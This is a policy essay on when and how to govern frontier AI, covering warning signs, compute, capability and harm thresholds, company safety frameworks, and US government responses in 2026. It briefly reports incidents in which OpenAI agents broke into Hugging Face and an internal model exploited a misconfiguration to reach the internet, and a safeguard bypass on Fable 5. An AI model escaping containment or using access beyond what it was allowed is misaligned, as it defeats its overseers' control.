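Leicht argues that effective safeguards can remove the small incidents that would have served as a warning, which bears directly on Ball's first condition. Good but imperfect safeguards will stop most careless or half-hearted criminals. Those who get through will tend to be determined and well organised, and they may do a great deal of harm on their first success. A period without incidents is therefore less reassuring, though this is no reason to have worse safeguards.

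The events of 2025 fit the argument about near-misses. Anthropic's announcement about Claude Opus 4 changed how the company released its model but did not make Congress act faster. Adler complained that the House of Representatives had just voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Forecasts did not prompt many people to act either. In November 2026, eighteen months after the NCSC's forecast, its chief executive, Richard Horne, was still criticising organisations for "doing tech on the cheap", according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*.

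The reaction to Mythos fits this pattern much less well. Nobody had been hurt, yet within three months the US government had set up a testing programme and started limiting who could use new models. The developer's decision to hold back a product it could have sold may have persuaded officials more than another test score. Mythos had also found flaws in software that people used every day, which made the danger easy to picture.

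Officials also quickly recognised AI's role in the attacks of autumn 2026. By early December, The Jakarta Post had listed recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said on 30 November that the world had reached a "tipping point" and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 the following year. He spoke the day before AISI published its Zero Energy results, so the attacks are more likely than the test to have prompted his remarks, although he may already have known about the test.

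Leicht's concern about late discovery is still serious for biology, because a pathogen carries no record of where its maker got advice. After a cyberattack, investigators can sometimes match the software left behind to known AI tools.

He also expected that an AI-assisted cyberattack would lead governments to tighten computer security and leave the models alone. The NCSC's advice in December fit that expectation, telling organisations to take exposed systems off the internet, patch flaws within hours and keep tested backups. Leicht allows that such measures may be good policy, and Kapoor and Narayanan would prefer them, but these measures give little protection against a biological danger.

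### Ball's first condition

In cybersecurity, the leap that Ball thought necessary did not fully happen. Models completed parts of attacks before they completed whole ones, and spies used them while the models still needed human help. Anyone who wanted to wait for evidence had it by November 2025 at the latest.

To judge whether the warning came early enough, we can measure from September 2026, when AI-assisted attacks began to rise. That rise was not a catastrophe, but it is the closest thing to a date of harm in the record. Each warning preceded that month by the following amount of time.

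| Warning | Months before September 2026 | 6-month safeguard ready? | 24-month safeguard ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC forecast, May 2025 | 16 | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's espionage report, November 2025 | 10 | Yes | No |
| First completed 32-step attack, April 2026 | 5 | No | No |
| OpenAI's statement on Astra, August 2026 | 1 | No | No |

The September attackers mostly used cheap models and old flaws, so testing the best models would not have been the right way to warn of their attacks. A worse attack may be further off, and the same warnings would then have left more time. Even so, the pattern of warnings is a reason not to wait. The earliest was also the vaguest, and the two most informative about particular models came too late for a safeguard that takes six months to put in place.

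Ball was therefore right that weaker forms of cyber capabilities would appear first, but the time between a weaker form and a stronger one can be too short to pass a new statute.

It is still unclear whether biology meets his first condition. A weaker form of the capability would probably let novices get a little further through a laboratory procedure, which only a large trial could detect. Safeguards may also be stopping the clumsy attempts that would have alerted the authorities. The next clear sign could come from an outbreak or from a larger trial with current models, which would cost money and take several months.

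## Where thresholds are set and what happens when a model crosses them

Anyone who plans to act on a warning has to decide beforehand which warning is enough to act on. AI rules set this threshold by the computation used to train a model, by what the model can do, or by how much harm it might cause. These three kinds of threshold matter most in the dispute over when to start governing.

| Threshold | What crosses it | When people can tell |
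|---|---|---|
| Computation: EU AI Act | A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Before training |
| Computation: California's SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning | Before training, or before the fine-tuning |
| Capability: OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity | A model that automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | After tests |
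| Capability: OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | A model that finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human help, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general goal | After tests |
| Capability: Anthropic's CB-1 | A model that significantly helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | After tests |
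| Capability: Anthropic's CB-2 | A model that significantly helps attackers make novel chemical or biological weapons | After tests |
| Harm: California's SB 53 | A foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident | As a forecast, until the harm occurs |
| Harm: Anthropic's draft federal bill, October 2026 | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion of damage | As a forecast, until the harm occurs |

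The thresholds that people can check earliest are the weakest indicators of danger. A developer knows how much computation it will use months before it has a model, but it can't tell from that number whether the model will be able to break into a power company's computer systems.

### Computation as a first filter

An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A developer can estimate the total used in training by multiplying six by the number of parameters the model uses at each step and the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for the base model behind R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

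The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that developers are expected under the EU law to know in advance when they will cross the threshold, because training takes so much planning. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Few companies were spending that much, so the rule did not affect most developers.

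In the EU, crossing the 10²⁵ threshold creates only a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. A developer can contest this by showing that its model is less capable than presumed (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, according to the text of the law reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. DeepSeek's base model was under the threshold, but the Commission could still have considered designating it.

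LawAI, a research institute, recommends much the same combination, calling computation an excellent initial filter and capability tests a promising complement. LawAI would judge any definition by how well it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is and how easy it is to change. A definition based on computation is clear but tracks risk poorly.

Training computation also predicts risk less well than it used to. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, and a count of training operations includes neither. If a company gives an old model better tools and lets it work on a problem for a week instead of an hour, the model may cross a capability threshold without any new training.

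### How a fixed line ages

A fixed cost threshold can quickly go out of date. California's vetoed SB 1047 included a $100 million training-cost threshold meant to identify the leading models, but within five months of the bill's passage it would have missed one, DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek's final training run reportedly cost under $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases, but the model would have stayed below the threshold even if the true cost had been ten times higher. Nobody had shown that R1 was dangerous, so missing it would not necessarily have led to a catastrophe.

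The threshold was too high to cover a cheap, capable model. A threshold can also become too low, as cheaper chips let more companies train models that cross it but are far behind the frontier. These two problems call for opposite corrections. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and better methods halve the requirement every year. After two years, the capability requires only 10²⁶ operations, and from then on developers can produce it without crossing California's threshold. Over the same two years, falling prices may have brought dozens of harmless models above the threshold. If a legislature raises the threshold to spare their developers, it will also exempt more models that have the dangerous capability.

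Winter and Bullock's answer is to let an agency update the definition. The current laws and proposals do this to very different degrees.

| Rule | Who can move the line | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | When the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art |
| SB 53 | The Californian legislature, advised by the state's Department of Technology | A new bill |
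| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Upwards only, with a review at least every two years |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Left open; an agency would review who is covered at least once a year | Safeguards against too much discretion |

The European Commission's *Article 51* page describes the most flexible threshold, which can be amended to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Under SB 53, the department only offers guidance on refining the law's scope, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading, SB 53* (2025). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists some of the factors to be considered under the law. Two of them, whether developers can tell that they are covered and whether outsiders can check, favour a simple numerical threshold.

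The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the computation threshold, but permits only increases. The Under Secretary could therefore raise the threshold to exempt companies whose models had fallen behind, but could not lower it in response to another DeepSeek. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026) describes this rulemaking power as "narrow". A one-way power does protect small companies from an agency that wants to expand, but it also removes the flexibility that was the reason for using an agency.

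An agency also needs staff who can tell when a threshold is out of date. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, contrasts the bill with an earlier House draft that authorised $100 million a year and special pay for technical experts. The author found no comparable provision for the Under Secretary's office.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid part of the problem by regulating large companies. A company's size changes more slowly than its models, and a rule that covers the whole company also covers its small models and the tools it builds around them. Anthropic's framework combines compute and company size, and would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would not cover a small company with a cheap but dangerous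 model, and Anthropic accepts that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense.

### Capability levels and who writes them

A capability threshold comes closest to what people are worried about, and it doesn't go out of date when training gets cheaper. But someone has to interpret it. OpenAI's High level refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and its Critical level to "many" hardened systems. If a model breaks into three of ten hardened networks, two honest testers could disagree about whether it is Critical. Karnofsky's proposed trigger, a 10% chance that a novice succeeds with the model's help, is more precise but much harder to measure.

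Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that it had not crossed CB-2. The two statements are compatible because help with a known weapon doesn't count towards CB-2, however well-resourced the attacker is. But the judgement then depends on how Anthropic distinguishes known weapons from novel ones, which outsiders would find hard to check without the test results.

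Legislators have mostly left these definitions to the companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would identify its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess its models against them, and decide whether to release a model or use it internally. A third party would help assess the risk of crossing the thresholds. SB 53 works in a similar way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach, arguing that the companies have much of the expertise and that legislators who fix the details too early may entrench bad ones. It also calls for government bodies to check what the companies claim.

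Checking is difficult if nobody has agreed on what to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposals for federal law and found that the company had specified the override of state laws in far more detail than the threshold definitions, the measurement methods or the institutions that would do the assessing. The institute thought policymakers would have to build most of what the system needs to work.

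Companies' thresholds can also be much higher than the law's. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 is meant to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Californian law sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk at 50 people and $1 billion, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under that law without posing the kind of risk that OpenAI's levels were designed to identify.

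### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Harm thresholds are the easiest to explain to the public, but officials can't tell whether a model crosses one by examining the model alone. They also have to predict what people will do with it, how well defences will work and how much damage will follow.

They aren't quite thresholds of expected harm either. Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size, so a 2% chance of $100 billion in damage has an expected cost of $2 billion, more than twice that of a guaranteed $900 million loss. California's definition, which FindLaw reproduces, would never cover the guaranteed loss, but would cover the 2% chance if that counts as a "material" risk, a term it doesn't define with a figure. It also counts only damage from a single incident, so a series of unrelated break-ins would not qualify, however much they cost in total.

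The federal bills have kept the numerical thresholds but changed the list of dangers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the harm must come from a model that gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, that evades control, or that, without meaningful human oversight, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes, such as theft or extortion. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that every American bill it compared set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion, while the EU also considers disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

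Anthropic's draft bill uses the same figures for a different purpose. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays Politico's 16 October report, says the government could block a model only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order.

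Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not regulate a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that AI-powered fraud would not count at all. The first objection is right that the government could not block such a model, but it goes too far because developers would still have to test their models and report serious incidents, whether or not anyone was hurt. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the leading companies had recently disclosed involved more than $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths.

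Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had taken the threshold from California law. He added that the threshold would not protect companies from liability and that it was probably time to revisit it. The blogger Zvi quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

The Californian precedent is a weak defence of the draft's figure. California uses its definition mainly to decide which dangers a company must plan for and disclose, so a high figure there reduces paperwork. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only if the danger met the same figure and was also imminent. A figure that is reasonable for planning and disclosure could easily be too high for stopping a model.

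Zvi argues that the break-in at Hugging Face would not have triggered anything, although any reasonable person would accept that OpenAI should have to report it. This conflates the duty to report an incident with the threshold for stronger government powers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the FRONTIER Act, notes that the bill requires a company to report an escape even if it does no damage, while the stronger powers apply only when there is a catastrophic risk. Cimino says Anthropic's draft also requires a report when a model breaks containment and reaches outside systems. The draft's $1 billion threshold refers to the risk of damage, not actual damage, so an official could at least argue that hundreds of agents attacking a company met it.

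Winning that argument in court would be hard. Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* cites the lawyer Nathan Calvin, who reports that the agency's head would have to show that no alternative could prevent the imminent catastrophe, and that the court would not defer to this finding. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law, because it would also stop states from suspending models.

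Charlie Bullock, whose own programme relies on flexible powers, was milder. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and saw one good reason for the difference, which was that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse an emergency shutdown power. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this. In June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, without applying any published threshold. Anthropic also has an obvious commercial interest in making a suspension difficult. Cimino says the bill would leave the government's other national security powers in place, which seems to conflict with the reported ban on any other department suspending a model.

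### OpenAI from High to Critical

OpenAI's models crossed two of its cybersecurity thresholds in 2026. On 5 February the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to launch under the High level for cybersecurity. The system card described the use of that level as a precaution. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

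OpenAI's April 2025 framework required adequate safeguards before release for models at the High level. At Critical, it also required them during development, and OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. This if-then commitment therefore left part of the "then" unspecified. Less than seven months after its first High model, OpenAI had to stop and work out what was required.

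OpenAI did partly stop. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. *Path to Astra* says the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. These pauses are evidence that the commitment had some force, since a company that saw the level as just a label would have had no reason to delay its own research. They are also evidence that the safeguards were not ready, because OpenAI would not have needed to pause if they had been.

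The safeguards against misuse by customers were stronger. OpenAI kept Astra's full cyber functions for a small group of testers, and the version it released to everyone else refuses advanced cyber requests. This staged access fits OpenAI's framework, which allows the release of a model, even one rated "Critical", once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Astra went on sale within two days.

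Containment inside the company was weaker. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's own, and in September, after Astra's designation, an internal model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. Lorica (2026) recounts in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards, and he regards much of what was missing as basic hygiene. Zvi reports that eight states have sued OpenAI, asking a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards.

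Rules that begin at release would have covered neither incident. The newer proposals also apply to internal use before release. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to decide, based on their risk assessments, whether to use a model internally, and Anthropic's draft would let a court halt internal use. Zvi, who rejects most of the draft, calls this a big improvement.

### Who decides that a model has crossed

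OpenAI decided when Astra was Critical, and Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2. A company has reasons to err in both directions. Declaring a high level brings delays and expensive security, but it also advertises the model's power. OpenAI's designation of Astra restricted what it could sell. Because this went against the company's immediate commercial interest, the designation is more credible than the opposite decision would have been. But if a company wrongly decided not to designate a model, outsiders would learn of it only if someone checked.

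Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, doubts that a company's own assessment is enough. He also doubts that government agencies can hire enough experts to replace it. Private testers could fill the gap, but he recalls that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky mortgage-backed securities received top grades.

Anthropic's draft runs some of the same risk. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. They would have to register with the department but would not need a licence, which Bullock criticizes. He expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would license auditors, who could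 lose their licences if the models they had verified proved inadequately protected or if their methods became obsolete. But it limits this assessment to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

Anthropic's June framework has a better way than its draft to keep companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the highly rated ones to developers, at least when the stakes are high. Cimino says Anthropic is still thinking about how to prevent evaluator shopping.

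### Anthropic's pledge and its competitors

A commitment to stop puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage when its rivals don't stop. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. In the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, this promise was no longer unconditional. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

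Anthropic's main reason was the one Karnofsky had given, that rivals would carry on. The argument is reasonable up to a point. If a rival will have the same model in three months, a pause delays the danger by three months at most, while Anthropic loses money and influence. But under the new condition, the pledge no longer applies in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest and people most wanted the promise. A company with a long lead has less need of a pledge because it can pause at little risk to its position. Rivals can also make the same calculation about Anthropic, in which case nobody pauses.

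The critics on LessWrong were therefore right that the commitment did not hold under competition. It's less clear that keeping it would have made anyone safer. The company never had to carry out a full pause, so nobody knows whether rivals would have paused too, ignored the pause or hired the company's staff.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has said that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and first checks that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is stricter than Anthropic's condition about a lead, because a rival must have released something dangerous, not merely be close behind. OpenAI would still decide whether that had happened.

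A law could remove the excuse by binding everyone. When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it argued that making safety practices mandatory would stop rivals from rolling back their commitments to gain an edge (Ticong, *Anthropic Backs SB 53*). Five months after SB 53 passed, Anthropic weakened its own commitments. The law did not prevent this because it requires a company to publish and follow a safety framework but lets the company rewrite it. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap. A developer that loosened its thresholds during a race would have 30 days to publish a justification, and it might already have released the model by then.

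## How quickly governments and defenders respond

A threshold is useful only if somebody acts when a model crosses it. Ball's third condition under which waiting would be dangerous was that governments stay indifferent for perhaps 6 to 18 months. Events in the United States tested this condition in 2026. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Congress had passed no law on dangerous AI models.

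### From Mythos to the White House accord

| Step | Date | Weeks since the previous step | Weeks since the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | – | 0 |
| President Trump postpones signing an order on AI and cybersecurity | 21 May | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | 2 June | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | 1.4 | 9.4 |
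| Commerce exempts some users of Mythos 5; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Commerce lifts the restrictions on Anthropic | 30 June | 0.6 | 12.0 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | 9 July | 1.3 | 13.3 |
| Deadline for the government's testing framework | 1 August | 3.3 | 16.6 |
| Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord | 29 September | 8.4 | 25.0 |
| Officials and the companies agree on deadlines | 3 December | 9.3 | 34.3 |
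| Deadline for hiring outside auditors | 31 December | 4.0 | 38.3 |
| Deadline for minimum internal controls | 31 January 2027 | 4.4 | 42.7 |

The government had an order ready in May. Most of the draft dealt with protecting the government's own computers. Its most disputed part would have let companies give officials a new model up to 90 days before release, Fortune (2026) reported. The White House cancelled the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning and reportedly passed on an industry worry that a voluntary review would become a licence requirement and slow American companies down.

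Twelve days later Trump signed an order with the same title and much the same content, but with a 30-day window. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which could come before public release, though press reports often described them as 30 days before public release. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence.

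The rest of the order was about defence. The cybersecurity agency had 30 days to issue directives protecting civilian federal systems and to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury also had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Project Glasswing had encountered a shortage of people to fix flaws, and these tasks address it.

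The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published a week after the order's first deadlines, notes that the order relied on money Congress had already approved and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse. Agencies therefore had deadlines but no new money to meet them. The report adds that the voluntary review would leave gaps if major developers did not take part, if the secret definition was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short to find a risk.

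### Which models the government restricted, and how

The restrictions of 12 June came from a letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to Anthropic, not from the new order. The letter covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while only a small number of Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

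Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company privately that it now needs an export licence. Commerce cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

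Neither provision fits the case well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd to apply a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to foreign nationals everywhere. It also doubts that people receive an export when they type a question and read the answer, because they never see the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions. But the department took the opposite view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would also grant the power over remote access that the letter relied on. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the restrictions a week later.

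Commerce had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. The next section discusses whether that justified withdrawing the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a filter that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. On 26 June Lutnick allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. These were over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

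OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 series (Sol, Terra and Luna), and it never received an order to restrict the models. It limited them to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). During this preview, officials approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). Some accounts say the government lifted both companies' restrictions at the end of June, but OpenAI's lasted until 8 July, when officials approved a broad launch.

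A request has no legal force, but OpenAI made its decision two weeks after the government forced a competitor's best models off the market. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes that action as an implicit threat to every developer. It also argues that the action starkly contradicts the order's promise not to create a licensing system. Strictly, the promise covers only what the order's section on frontier models authorises, and Commerce relied on a different law. Developers still learned that joining the voluntary process would not protect them from a compulsory one.

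### A secret framework and a voluntary accord

*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported two days after the 1 August deadline that, according to a White House official, the government had finished its testing framework on time. The framework may not have been quite final, because officials and companies met on 4 August to go over what *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) calls the current draft. The order had classified the test and the threshold but not the framework, and the White House kept all three from the public.

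Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, since a published list of dangerous tasks could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. The government seems to have less reason to hide the procedure for submitting a model. A small developer that wasn't at the meeting can't tell whether it should take part, and outside researchers can't check whether 30 days is enough for the tests. The framework met its deadline but didn't address Ball's complaint about unknown standards.

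The accord of 29 September addressed the danger of companies losing control of their own models, whereas the June order addressed misuse by outsiders. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business, signed the accord about eleven weeks after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. They promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by their boards, but the accord has no legal force.

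The companies took another nine weeks to set dates. Reuters reported that they agreed on 3 December that by the end of the month they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for making sure that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then too. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), described the accord as nonbinding and counted four goals with deadlines.

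Four weeks is enough time to hire an auditor but leaves the auditor hardly any time to examine anything, so the board committees may have little to review in January. The minimum standards are due more than six months after the break-in that made them necessary. By then, OpenAI had paused some of its training and tightened its controls without waiting for the accord. In this case the companies could move faster than the government because the weaknesses were in their own networks.

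### How long a law takes

All these steps were executive actions or private promises. Legislation takes much longer, as three laws show. Times in the table are in calendar months.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | In effect | Months to adopt | Months from adoption to effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 38 | 14 | 52 |
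| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 9 | 13 | 22 |

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Governments and members of the European Parliament added them during the negotiations, and the governments agreed on their first version in December 2022. The rules took effect 32 months later, but the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking them until a year after that, in August 2026.

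California's law looks quick partly because the work had started earlier. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, then asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. California's frontier AI law took effect 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced. By June 2026, Illinois had also passed a law, which adds outside audits.

Even SB 53's twelve months are longer than the four to seven months open-weight models have recently taken to catch up with closed ones. If legislators started drafting the day a capability appeared and worked as fast as California did, the law would take effect five to eight months after anyone could download a model with that capability.

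Legislatures can be much faster after a disaster. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. This speed supports Ball's early confidence that governments would act. It also supports his later fear of rules written in a crisis, because legislators had little time to study the bill before voting on it.

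Federal bills pending at the end of 2026 included the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress describes as another early attempt to deal with these risks, and the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require tests of certain models before deployment. The Congressional Research Service also mentions a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would set rules for transparency and security testing. Congress could also weaken existing rules while it works out new ones, because a bipartisan draft would temporarily override some state AI laws, as the law firm Pillsbury noted in June.

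Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought a major AI bill unlikely in 2026 and urged the executive branch to prepare in the meantime. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats won the midterm elections and have reason to want a published procedure that limits the president's discretion, but Trump can veto a bill that creates one. If a bill introduced that January moved as quickly as SB 53, it would take effect in January 2028, 21 months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

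### How long a defence takes

A new rule protects people only once developers or defenders change what they do. Those changes can take anywhere from days to years, and that variation matters more than how quickly any government acts.

The quickest defence is a filter on a model that runs on its developer's servers. Anthropic built, tested and approved a new filter for Fable 5 within 18 days of the Commerce letter. It already had the staff because it had doubled the number of people working on such safeguards in the month before launch. A developer that had to hire a team first would have taken longer.

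Patching a program takes from days to many months. Companies that own their code have patched large numbers of flaws within three weeks, but most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by May still had no known patch five months later. Hospitals and power companies must then install the patch, and some of their machines are so old that nobody writes patches for them.

Getting every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen orders takes longer. Many suppliers have voluntarily compared each order with a database of dangerous sequences for more than a decade. In April 2024 the White House published a framework that was due to require researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen, starting about a year later. Suppliers would have until October 2026, 30 months after publication, to start checking pieces as short as 50 nucleotides. That timetable did not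 hold, because Trump told officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework.

The time needed to build a stockpile depends mostly on how much manufacturers can produce beyond current demand. If a country wants 300 million protective masks in reserve, and its manufacturers can supply 20 million a month beyond what hospitals already use, building the stockpile takes 15 months. Paying for more production would shorten this, but new machines also take time to build, and other countries will want the same machines once an outbreak has begun.

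Vaccines are slower still if the disease is new. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine eleven months later. The first volunteer received a trial dose of Moderna's vaccine on 16 March, about nine weeks after the genome appeared, and most of the remaining time went into testing whether the vaccines worked and were safe. Researchers could start the trial that quickly because they had already spent years working on related viruses and on the mRNA method.

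Flu vaccines have an older and better-known production process. Scientists identified a new H1N1 flu strain in April 2009, and Americans received the first doses of a vaccine in early October. The autumn wave of infections peaked later that month, before most people could get vaccinated.

### Why the same interval suits software better than biology

Suppose defenders start work on the day a frontier model first has a dangerous capability, and anyone can download an equally capable model four to seven months later. This table compares those four to seven months with the lead times above.

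| Defence | Time needed in the example | Ready in 4 months? | Ready in 7 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on a hosted model | Less than 3 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Company patches its own software | Weeks | Mostly | Mostly |
| Volunteers patch open-source software | More than 5 months for most reported flaws | Mostly not | Unclear |
| DNA screening by suppliers to federally funded researchers | 12 months, or 30 for short pieces | No | No |
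| National mask stockpile | 15 months | No | No |
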